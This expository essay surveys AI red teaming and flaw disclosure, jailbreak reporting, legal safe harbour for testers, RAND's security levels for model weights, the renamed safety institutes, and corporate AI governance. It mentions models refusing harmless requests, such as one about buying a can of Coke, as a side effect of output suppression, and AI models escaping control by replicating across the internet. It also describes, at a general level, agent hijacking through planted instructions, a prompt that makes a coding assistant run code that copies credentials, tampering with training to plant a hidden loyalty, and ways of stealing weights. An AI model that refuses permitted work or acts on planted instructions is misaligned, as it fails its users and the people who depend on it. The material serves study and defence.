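Feffer and colleagues looked at six red-teaming exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. Most of the exercises had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and did not clearly state who might cause it or how. Testers with little time tended to go back to whatever was easiest to break, although the organisers had hoped that open instructions would produce varied results. Paid members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported testing for six or seven months before release.

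Of the 104 papers, 69 studied only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, while 19 studied only harms that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data. Fourteen covered both and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues considered this focus on disputed harms a poor use of effort, partly because attempts to suppress disputed outputs had made some models refuse harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke. The count doesn't show which harms are worse, though, since people can suffer from hate speech even if they disagree about where it begins.

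All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold its model. The developers may have fixed the problems before release, but only three of the exercises resulted in published examples of what the testers had found, and developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the model had improved. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

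DEF CON was blunter in its first *Hackers' Almanack*, which it wrote for policymakers with the University of Chicago. The almanack came out in February 2025, just before heads of state and AI executives met in Paris to discuss AI (Axios, *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says*, 2025). One chapter is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". Its main author, Cattell, who had helped to run the 2023 contest and write its report, argued that nobody can say whether a model has failed until someone has written down what it is supposed to do. Developers publish documents called model cards for this purpose, but in his view most of them are inadequate.

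Cattell and his colleagues had tried a different format at DEF CON in August 2024. Nearly 500 people tested a single model against its model card. To win a bounty, they had to show that the model departed significantly from the card and, because its answers varied, that their inputs were statistically likely to produce the bad result. Judges spent the weekend reading every report by hand. The organisers paid a total of $7,850 to 48 people, an average of about $164, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluation before the event. Cattell wanted the process to make any break "expensive and short lived", though he didn't expect it to make a model unbreakable.

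Spelda and Stritecky (2025), two political scientists in Prague, raise a more theoretical objection in *Security practices in AI development*. Developers train a model to follow human preferences, have a red team look for gaps, retrain the model on whatever the team found, and perhaps repeat the process. They argue that no number of repetitions can guarantee safety, and compare the problem with software testing. A program that makes 60 yes-or-no decisions in a row can run in about a billion billion ways, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 36,000 years. Testers therefore have to try a sample and assume that the program behaves similarly in the remaining cases.

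A system can pass a test on a good sample of requests and still fail many times in use. If a red team runs 100,000 randomly chosen requests and none of them fails, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. For a chatbot that answers ten million requests a day, that still allows up to 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker will deliberately send requests that don't.

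According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies filled this gap with routines and public statements that made their safety claims acceptable to regulators. They call this securitisation. The term usually means presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify extraordinary measures, but they mean that organisations use routine risk management to gain the authority to say what is safe. As evidence, they say Biden's order accepted alignment training and red teaming as sufficient. Their argument about securitisation is harder to establish than their point about testing, because officials may have known that red teaming guaranteed nothing and still asked for it as the best test available.

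### What the imperfect tests did find

Feffer and colleagues favoured keeping red teaming because, in every exercise they studied, it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Microsoft's red team also answered the sceptics in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes its tests of more than 100 products. The team used a common scheme for describing threats and attacked whole systems as well as the models inside them. This is a company's account of its own work, but it suggests that the missing threat models were an avoidable fault of particular exercises.

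Many harms from AI also have no attacker, so a conventional security test could easily miss them. For this reason, Khlaaf suggested that safety engineers' risk assessment methods may suit such harms better than threat modelling. For example, a chatbot can give dangerous medical advice to an honest patient without anyone attacking it. A roomful of people chatting to the model for 50 minutes might well find that fault, but testers who specialise in breaking into networks might never think to look for it.

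Policy researchers made some of the same criticisms as the hackers. Friedler, Singh and colleagues set out the method's limits for a policy audience in *AI Red-Teaming is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*. CSET thought the 2023 contest was a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing, but warned regulators not to equate red teaming with testing. The two groups probably agreed more on this question than the title of Cattell's chapter suggests.

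### How practitioners report a software flaw

Cattell wanted AI companies to adopt the flaw disclosure programmes that software companies already had. Adam Shostack, a security consultant, explains the usual procedure in an appendix to the *Almanack*. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Microsoft's Windows Server. Publishing the details straight away would put every company that runs the software at greater risk, so she tells Microsoft privately, and its engineers write, test and release a fix. She then publishes her findings, usually after an agreed delay, often 90 days.

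If the flaw affects several companies' products, she can report it to a coordinator instead. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports to the affected companies and arranged publication dates since 1988. Since 1999, a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) has given each known software flaw it lists a standard number, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one.

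Reporting a flaw privately works well when both sides cooperate. During an AI contest at DEF CON in 2024, competitors found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers released a fix in about a week. In another of Shostack's cases, a researcher noticed that an insurer's website displayed people's full social security numbers by default. The researcher told the insurer and the state insurance commissioner, but months later the problem still wasn't fixed. Publishing the flaw might have forced the insurer to act, but it would also have shown thieves where to find the numbers.

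### Why AI flaws are harder to report

A software flaw usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, but a language model may give a bad answer to a prompt only occasionally. If it does so 2% of the time, an engineer who tries the reported prompt 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may close the case. After a repair, the engineer would need about 150 clean attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 2%. For this reason, AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* asked people to write bug reports as statistical statements about a set of prompts.

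An attack that works on one company's model often works on others. A researcher who finds one may need to contact a dozen companies, and if the first company fixes its model and lets her publish, users of the other models are exposed.

Flaws are also hard to fix. There is often no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model or filter its inputs, and a slightly reworded prompt may still work. If the weights are public, copies already downloaded remain unfixed. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

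Shostack had a more basic doubt about delaying disclosure. Keeping a software flaw secret until it is fixed protects innocent customers, but with many uses of AI the only party at risk is the company whose model misbehaved. If he is right, a delay may mostly spare that company embarrassment. The case for delay depends on the flaw. A researcher has little reason to keep quiet for 90 days if she can make a chatbot insult her, but very good reason if she can make it explain how to build a chemical weapon.

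### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who looked for flaws also risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the major companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that had exposed flaws in their models. Some companies protected security researchers, but generally only for work on traditional problems such as access to other people's accounts, and not for testing whether a model would produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

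"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Other researchers said they had chosen safer subjects or shared their results only with friends. Much of this evidence came from informal conversations, and the paper notes that its sample left out anyone whom the rules had deterred from starting.

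They asked companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. In the United States, a company could otherwise sue under laws against unauthorised computer access or against bypassing technical protections for copyrighted material. Under a technical safe harbour, a company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would offer an independent appeal when it did. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, so that companies couldn't favour their friends.

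Criminals could claim to be researchers to get this protection. Longpre and colleagues replied that protection would depend on what people had done, judged afterwards, so anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. That test works better in court than in a company's monitoring system, which has to decide within minutes whether to block an account. The proposal also couldn't protect anyone from prosecution, since in some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any reason. In response to a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the new wording somewhat ambiguous.

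### One report for every affected company

A year later some of the same researchers proposed a full reporting system. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a paper with 34 authors, whose employers included the bug-reporting companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Google and Microsoft. The paper proposed a standard form for recording which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policy it violates and how often the bad output appears. A new coordination centre would pass each report to all the affected companies and set a date for publication. Most existing bounties covered only security, and the paper proposed that companies also pay for reports of safety flaws.

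In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a working website where anyone can describe a flaw once and prepare a report for every company and database it concerns. The form has six required questions and up to 30 optional ones. FLARE-AI still needs organisations willing to receive the reports. At launch, only a few had agreed to take them directly, and users had to download the reports for the rest as files.

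In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work at AI safety organisations and are campaigning for reform, wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, a researcher had to apply to a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which could keep the findings secret even after the company had fixed the problem. It was unclear whether the agreements allowed researchers to warn another company whose model had the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Barton-Cooper says he reported a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address in October 2025 and got only an automated reply.

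Anthropic has a more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and they can warn other companies and publish after agreeing on a date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this channel is more open because Anthropic was responding to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly cut off access to one of the company's models over an alleged jailbreak. They doubt the reason is that cyberattacks are more dangerous than weapons of mass destruction.

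Formal government rules are harder to find. On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, including its instruction to write red-teaming guidelines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* recommends that governments support a central body for flaw reports and prioritize buying AI systems that outsiders have evaluated.

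### Accidents and attacks on the same form

A flaw is a weakness that might cause harm, while an incident is a case where harm has occurred. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has developed a common format for reporting AI incidents, and standards bodies are considering building on it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD.AI site, warns that security practitioners may not use the format because it lacks information they need. The article gives its authors' own views, not the OECD's.

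The article gives examples of both kinds of incident. A traffic camera in Britain read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated driver. Nobody had attacked the system, so investigators mainly need to know what happened, who was harmed and how to prevent it. In China, fraudsters allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past a facial recognition check. Here investigators also need to know how hard the method is to use, how many criminals know it, and which other products share the weakness. The answers determine whether to publish. If many criminals already know the method, a public warning helps everyone else, but if few do, it is safer to keep quiet until there is a fix.

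Security practitioners in product safety discussions complain that their colleagues neglect attackers, while practitioners who demand a detailed account of the "attack" in a human rights case can obscure the important facts. The article suggests either adding security questions that appear only when relevant, or marking security incidents and sending them through a separate process. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat also recommended parallel processes in *Building Trust* (2024). They reasoned that a software vulnerability exists from the day someone writes the code, while people's view of what counts as a harmful output can change years after a model's release. They wanted to keep both processes under one risk programme, because a prompt injection attack can also make a model produce harmful content.

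Separate processes for accidents and attacks only work if someone can sort the reports, and the person filling in the form may not know whether there was an attacker. The traffic camera's misreading of a shirt as a number plate looks like an accident, but once the story is public, anyone can cause the same mistake deliberately by printing a stranger's number plate on a shirt.

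## Protecting model weights and renaming the safety institutes, 2022 to 2025

A company can respond to a flaw report by retraining its model, filtering requests or closing a criminal's account, but it can't do any of this to a stolen copy. Someone who has a model's weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then use it unmonitored. Laws and policies that apply to the developer probably won't constrain the thief, who may work for a foreign intelligence agency. For this reason, many AI governance specialists who had taken little interest in computer security came to care a great deal about protecting model weights.

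### What governance experts wanted in 2023

Support for this kind of security was already strong in spring 2023. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They invited 92 people and 51 replied, about half of them from such companies.

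Almost everyone agreed that the companies should have a plan for responding to cyberattacks (97.4% of the 39 people who answered) and should protect themselves against espionage (97.4% of 38). Fewer wanted a system to track every copy of a powerful model's weights (76.9% of 39). Of all 51 respondents, 88.2% favoured "military-grade" security, which would eventually match or exceed that of intelligence agencies. But only 78.4% agreed that companies should comply with information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, and 13.7% said they didn't know.

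A security practitioner would find that order odd, because a company that can't meet a standard used by ordinary businesses has little hope of keeping out an intelligence agency. Most respondents weren't practitioners, which probably explains the order. Schuett and colleagues chose them mainly for their record in AGI safety and governance, and later suspected that the question about standards had given examples that were too specific. Respondents also agreed with nearly all 50 proposals, which got 85.2% support on average, partly because the wording was abstract and nobody had to say what they would give up to carry the proposals out.

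### RAND's five security levels

Later in 2023, AI companies began to publish policies that promised stronger security as their models became more dangerous. The companies often specified which attackers a model should withstand, but not which measures would stop them. RAND tried to specify those measures in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

RAND concentrated on weights because they contain the results of so much expensive work. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model like it cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Weights also looked easier to guard than other secrets, because an engineer can memorise a model's design but not terabytes of numbers, and most people who use a model never need to copy its weights.

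RAND interviewed 32 people, 22 of whom worked in security: eight at frontier AI companies, six in government, six elsewhere in the industry, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, it listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It included a method if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was emerging and likely, or if several of them vouched for attacks that had never become public.

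Some of the 38 attack methods would be familiar to any practitioner, such as guessing passwords or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Attackers began their breach of LastPass, a password manager, by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years. Other methods include bribing staff, getting a spy hired, reading the signals that leak from electronic equipment, and sending in armed men. Anyone can spend $180 on a USB cable that gives them full remote control of a device.

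The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each score was for a single operation against an average technology company with basic defences, so the total risk can be much higher. If a method works one time in twenty and 40 groups try it independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker. It assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method that the defence blocks.

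| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disloyal employees | A restricted interface to the weights, two independent layers of defence |
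| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, but not about the top two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Practitioners would normally settle such a disagreement by looking at past attacks, but many national security experts told RAND that the public had never learned of the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew about. They may well be right, though the case for the most expensive defences then depends partly on testimony that outsiders can't check.

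Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post written for the AI safety community, warned that security strong enough to stop state attackers would slow safety research a lot. Safety researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights, so a rule that governance specialists want for safety reasons could delay these researchers' work.

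The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a company's model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) of two bytes each, making a two-terabyte file. If the model answers ten million requests a day with an average of four kilobytes of text, the company has to let 40 gigabytes out daily. A thief who replaced every answer with a piece of the file would need 50 days, and customers would complain within minutes. A thief who used only one per cent of the traffic would need almost 14 years. On these figures the limit looks very effective, as some of the experts said, but the company sometimes has to move a whole model to another data centre, and every exception gives a thief a faster way to take the weights. Other experts told RAND that the limits would not work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

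### How far companies had climbed by 2026

RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It didn't say which level any company had reached or should reach. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most of the companies at level 2 or 3 and estimated that level 5 could take five years of research and development.

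Companies tightened their defences. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic limited the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, but it said that its new protections were not designed to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. In *Security*, a talk from about the same time, Lisa Thiergart said that the leading companies could not withstand a state that made them a priority target, and were not on track to have level 5 security available. She pointed out that a Google engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. A company at level 3 should usually be able to stop an insider like that.

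RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) was little more specific about the companies' progress, saying only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Outsiders cannot easily be more precise, because a company that published a full account of its defences would help attackers. A policy can require level 4, but to check whether a company has reached it, a regulator will therefore need inspectors with security experience and permission to examine its defences.

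### Securing the company or securing the system

Practitioners who work on deployed AI systems objected that all this effort protects AI companies and does little for their customers. People in AI policy had adopted one of the three meanings of "AI security", the one concerning theft by foreign states, while many of these practitioners had spent years on another. They worry about prompt injection, corrupted training data, and free models that run malicious code when loaded. Protecting OpenAI's model weights doesn't prevent any of these. RAND left poisoned training data and most prompt injection out of its report because neither is a likely way to steal weights, but acknowledged that protecting other parts of AI systems also mattered.

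Rescorla thinks developers can't practically prevent sophisticated users from misusing a model, because its safeguards are only modestly effective. If so, a competent criminal may not need to steal the weights, because an ordinary account and a good jailbreak would be enough. Theft still has advantages, since nobody can close the criminal's account or read the logs, and the criminal can retrain the model for a particular crime. But theft adds less harm than it would if the safeguards worked well, which weakens the case for making weight protection the first priority.

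The other challenge comes from models that anyone can download. In mid-2026 Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that open-weight models had become extremely useful for cyberattacks. It cited a safety evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, was competitive on structured security tasks with the leading American models available at its release. If open-weight models are only months behind, protecting the best weights delays misuse by only months. That delay could still greatly help a team that needs time to repair software or prepare for a new biological danger, but it is much less useful than permanently keeping the ability from people who would misuse it.

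People in the AI safety community have often replied that work on today's business systems is too short-term, because the worst risks come from far more capable future systems. An assistant that leaks a customer's emails does limited damage, and the company that sells it has a commercial reason to fix it. If a hostile state steals a model that can help design a weapon, nobody can get it back. Businesses already pay for security against such leaks, so a philanthropist might reasonably spend money on preventing the theft of dangerous models.

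This reply works better for deciding where to put the next donation than for deciding which problems matter, because businesses pay to protect themselves and may spend too little when somebody else would bear the loss. The two problems also overlap more than either side tends to admit, since the weakness that practitioners complain about can be a step in the theft that governance specialists fear. One of RAND's 38 methods is "prompt-triggered code execution", where an attacker uses a prompt to make an AI system run code. For example, an engineer at an AI company might ask a coding assistant to read a web page that contains hidden instructions to run a program. The program could copy the engineer's credentials, which the attacker could then use to get closer to the weights.

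An attacker might also prefer to change a model rather than steal it. *Implications of the AI security gap* argued that sabotage alone could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A spy who could tamper with training might give a model a hidden loyalty, and the developer would then sell that model to governments and companies. To prevent this, the developer has to protect the training data and check what the model has learned. Practitioners who study poisoned data have been working on that problem for years, mostly with much smaller systems.

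### Brundage and Rohlf on "security doomerism"

In June 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, brought the two sides together on an episode of The AI Policy Podcast, *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* (2025). Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, had been head of policy research at OpenAI. Rohlf was a security engineer at Meta and one of the experts RAND had consulted. They spent nearly half an hour on weights and then about five minutes on "AI security doomerism", although in their essays they used "doomer" for different people.

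In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage used the term "security doomer", partly as a joke, for people who think that companies can't protect AI from theft by capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He conceded most of their premises. An attacker has to succeed only once, and employees complain even about two-factor login. No company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved its speed for security would soon fall behind. American companies also couldn't insist on security clearances, because too many essential staff were foreign citizens.

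He disagreed about what followed from this. He would give up on keeping most algorithmic secrets, which an employee can pass on in a sentence or two, and concentrate on protecting the weights of the few most sensitive models. (RAND was more hopeful, and in 2026 called the problem of protecting such secrets "not intractable".) Governments could share the cost by paying for research on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, and for well-documented software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. Brundage pointed out that people have kept other valuable things safe. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and the organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely protect digital keys whose theft could cost billions.

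The comparison with keys is the better of the two, because those keys are in constant use. But a key is small and does one simple job, so engineers can lock it inside a small device that does the calculation without ever releasing the key. A large model needs many chips at once. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI, but nobody had yet built them at the necessary scale.

Rohlf's doomers were people who expected AI systems to escape human control. In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) examined what a model would need to spread by itself across the internet. It would have to earn or steal money for computing power, or break into other people's machines. Criminals had written self-spreading programs for decades, but these had become rarer as software grew harder to attack and companies installed fixes faster. He thought uncontrolled replication was extremely unlikely in the short to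 medium term. He also thought developers could contain AI agents with the isolation techniques that already protect web browsers and phones, though he made an exception for prompt injection.

He wrote this in October 2024, when, as he said, no model could find and exploit software flaws well enough. That claim held for about eighteen months, until Anthropic announced Mythos. His advice on isolation doesn't depend on that claim. He told developers to assume the model would study the barriers around it, and to keep those barriers simple enough to test.

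The two men could agree on quite a lot. Brundage wanted governments to treat theft by states as a problem they could partly solve, and nothing in Rohlf's essay on replication contradicts him. In another essay, *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*, Rohlf (2024) even predicted that states might race to develop or steal AI for cyber operations. The two men differed more over which policy mistakes they feared. Brundage worried that governments and companies would do too little because perfect security was impossible. Rohlf complained of "alarmist narratives" that ignored how much AI could help defenders, and thought that scenarios bordering on science fiction made "terrible policy".

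### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. Both were renamed within two years. On 11 February 2025, the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute.

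The British government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, attack computers, commit fraud and produce images of child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

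For people concerned with catastrophic risk, this was mostly true. The AI Security Institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Other governance specialists lost more. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected that the government had removed bias from the security institute's remit. An unfair decision about someone's benefits or job application can do serious harm without any attacker, but such decisions were now clearly outside that remit.

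The new name was less encouraging for AI security practitioners than it first appeared, because the government's examples were mainly about protecting the public from people who misuse AI rather than protecting AI systems from attack. The examples did not include, for instance, the risk that a hospital's AI system would follow instructions hidden in patients' emails.

On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre would be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, and would examine "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems and oppose what Lutnick considered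 unnecessary foreign regulation of American companies.

The American centre's remit was closer to what practitioners meant by AI security, but some of that work had begun under the old name. In January 2025 the institute's researchers tested how often an attacker could hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it handled. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks designed for the agent's model succeeded 81% of the time. In September 2025 CAISI ran similar tests on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on the most secure of these models were, on average, twelve times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models it tested.

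A bank choosing between these models would want to know both this comparison and how often the American agents failed, since a model can be twelve times safer than a bad one and still be too dangerous to give access to customers' accounts. An agency that must both measure security and promote American technology has a reason to emphasize the comparison.

### The argument over securitisation

The DeepSeek tests illustrate what worries critics of securitisation, the treatment of AI as a matter of national security. Officials who see a model as a strategic asset may have reasons to hide its flaws, restrict independent research and hurry it into use before a rival catches up. Practitioners remember that key escrow would have made everyone's messages less safe in the name of security. Rohlf adds that using AI for cyber defence could start an arms race. If one country greatly improves its defences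 this way, others may fear that it is preparing to attack, because the same tools can do both, or that they will lose a cheap way to spy. Either fear could be enough, even if the first country only wanted to stop ransomware.

Others argue that governments have to treat AI this way because the threat comes from governments. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay that many people in AI policy read, accused the leading companies of treating security "as an afterthought" and handing their most important secrets to China. It compared them with the physicists who debated in 1939 whether to stop publishing research on nuclear fission in case the Nazis learned from it. Brundage's reason is more ordinary. A theft that the public never hears about might harm a company's users and the country without harming the company. The company will then probably spend too little on security unless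 somebody makes it spend more, as the EU has since tried to do by law for the largest models. If RAND is right about level 5, companies also can't stop the most capable states without advice from people who have worked for such a state.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) went furthest in this direction in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons and proposed a form of deterrence in which each great power knows that its rivals would sabotage any attempt it made to dominate them through AI. They also wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which requires good protection for weights. These two aims conflict at the top of RAND's scale, because sabotage can deter a country only if its AI projects are vulnerable, and many measures that stop a foreign agency from copying the weights would also make it harder for that agency to sabotage the project.

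Governments can help protect weights without making everything about AI secret. Under RAND's level 4, a company would restrict sensitive details of how it guards its weights, which is sensible when few people need those details and a spy would find them useful. Rohlf wants the boundaries around AI agents designed in the open, since attackers will study them anyway and secrecy doesn't make them stronger. Thousands of companies may rely on the same kind of sandbox, and they are better off if a friendly researcher finds a flaw in it and is free to tell them.

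## AI governance offices and security teams inside companies, 2023 to 2026

Most companies that use AI rent a model from someone else, so they have no model weights to guard. They still have to decide which employees may use the model, for what purpose and with whose data. From about 2023, many companies gave these decisions to an AI governance office, and security teams began working on the same products as colleagues who often came from privacy or law.

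### How companies divide the work

An AI project usually starts with a business request. Gu, in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*, describes lawyers who want to review contracts faster and a clinical team with many documents to analyse. Gu, the chief information security officer (CISO) in China for the consumer health company Haleon, says such requests rarely arrive through a well-designed process.

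Governance staff typically add an AI tool to an inventory and do the risk and legal checks, while the security team controls who can reach the tool, monitors it and responds if something goes wrong. Companies differ mainly in when the two offices work together. At Mastercard, according to Sentinella and colleagues, a core team that includes lawyers, compliance officers and data scientists screens AI projects and calls in cybersecurity specialists as needed. This saves the specialists' time, but the core team has to recognise a security problem before it can ask for help. At Boston Consulting Group (BCG), security, legal and data protection specialists record risks and remedies in the same software. Telus, a Canadian telecoms company, lets any employee join a "purple team" that attacks AI tools before release and suggests repairs.

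These are large companies describing their own programmes, and many others have far fewer people. The IAPP found that organisations had an average of about nine people with AI governance duties, and that 17% of those with a governance function had only one. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites an earlier survey in which more than half of those designing an approach to AI governance were building on a privacy programme, and more than 40% used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

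### A hospital tool in two offices

McNamara's *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently* uses the example of a healthcare organisation that buys an AI tool for triage or documentation. McNamara has been a nurse practitioner for 20 years and is also a threat hunter for US Army Cyber Command, where he looks for attackers that automatic defences have missed.

Suppose the tool reads new patients' notes and recommends who should see a doctor first. In McNamara's account, the governance office asks about privacy notices, the vendor, human oversight and legal obligations. The security team asks whether an attacker could gradually make the recommendations worse by manipulating the inputs, how the hospital would notice, and what records would reveal misuse. It also asks what happens when busy staff come to depend on the tool.

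Both offices have a reason to limit which records the tool can open. AI assistants often inherit the permissions of the person using them, so if a nurse's account can open every record in the hospital, the tool can too. A privacy lawyer and a security practitioner would ask the IT department for much the same change, though the lawyer would call it data minimisation and the practitioner would call it least privilege.

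Governance offices and security teams are more likely to disagree about oversight. A governance office may be satisfied if a nurse has to approve each AI recommendation. McNamara has watched care teams get so used to these recommendations that they treat them as decisions. He has seen the same thing in security, and cites a 2024 survey in which security teams ignored 62% of their alerts. This is a good argument against relying on a nurse's approval, but it also weakens his own remedy of monitoring the tool more closely, which would send more alerts to security staff who already ignore most of them.

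Monitoring could cause another dispute. To spot suspicious requests, the security team may have to record what nurses type, which creates a second store of medical information. The privacy office will want to delete these records quickly, but the security team may need them for longer, because an attack that degrades the tool slowly might take months to show up.

Neither list of questions in McNamara's example covers whether the tool improves triage. If it ranks 300 patients a day and gets 2% of them wrong, it makes six mistakes. If nurses catch half, three remain. Without the tool, nurses might have made five mistakes, or only one. Until the hospital measures this, it can't know whether to keep the tool, even if the risk assessment is thorough and the security is good. Somebody also needs to decide who may switch the tool off at night, and check whether the nurses on duty can still do triage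 without it.

McNamara wants companies to involve security staff starting when they choose a system. This is sensible, but his article is an opinion piece with no figures showing that companies that do this have fewer failures.

### Who is in charge

The answer depends a good deal on who is asked. IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* (2024), which the consulting and accounting firm EY sponsored, found that 63% of organisations had given their privacy function some responsibility for AI governance. The IAPP's next survey, in spring 2024, asked who had primary responsibility. Privacy's share was then only 22%, and security's was far smaller. (AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* gives privacy 67%, which is probably the same survey's figure for confidence in complying with the AI Act.)

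A survey of security practitioners gave a different result. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked more than 300 of them who was primarily accountable for decisions about AI security. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) reports that the most common answer was the CISO or central security leadership, but at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared the job with no main owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation hadn't settled the question. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a company may put a privacy lawyer in charge of AI governance and the CISO in charge of AI security. The company still has to decide which of them can stop a product launch.

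The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveyed 536 practitioners and IT staff for a report sponsored by Backslash Security, a security company. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that 76% of security teams now had some role in governing their company's AI, up from 68% a year earlier. The share with a formal programme for managing AI risk rose only from 35% to 36%. One respondent said the role was to "draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore".

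SANS also asked 57 senior security leaders whether they had a formal programme, and 50% said they did. Bromiley concludes that leaders and practitioners see different programmes. That may be right, but with so few leaders, the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 28 percentage points, even if both samples were random. The two groups may also work for different companies. It would be fairer to compare the answers of a security chief and an analyst at the same company.

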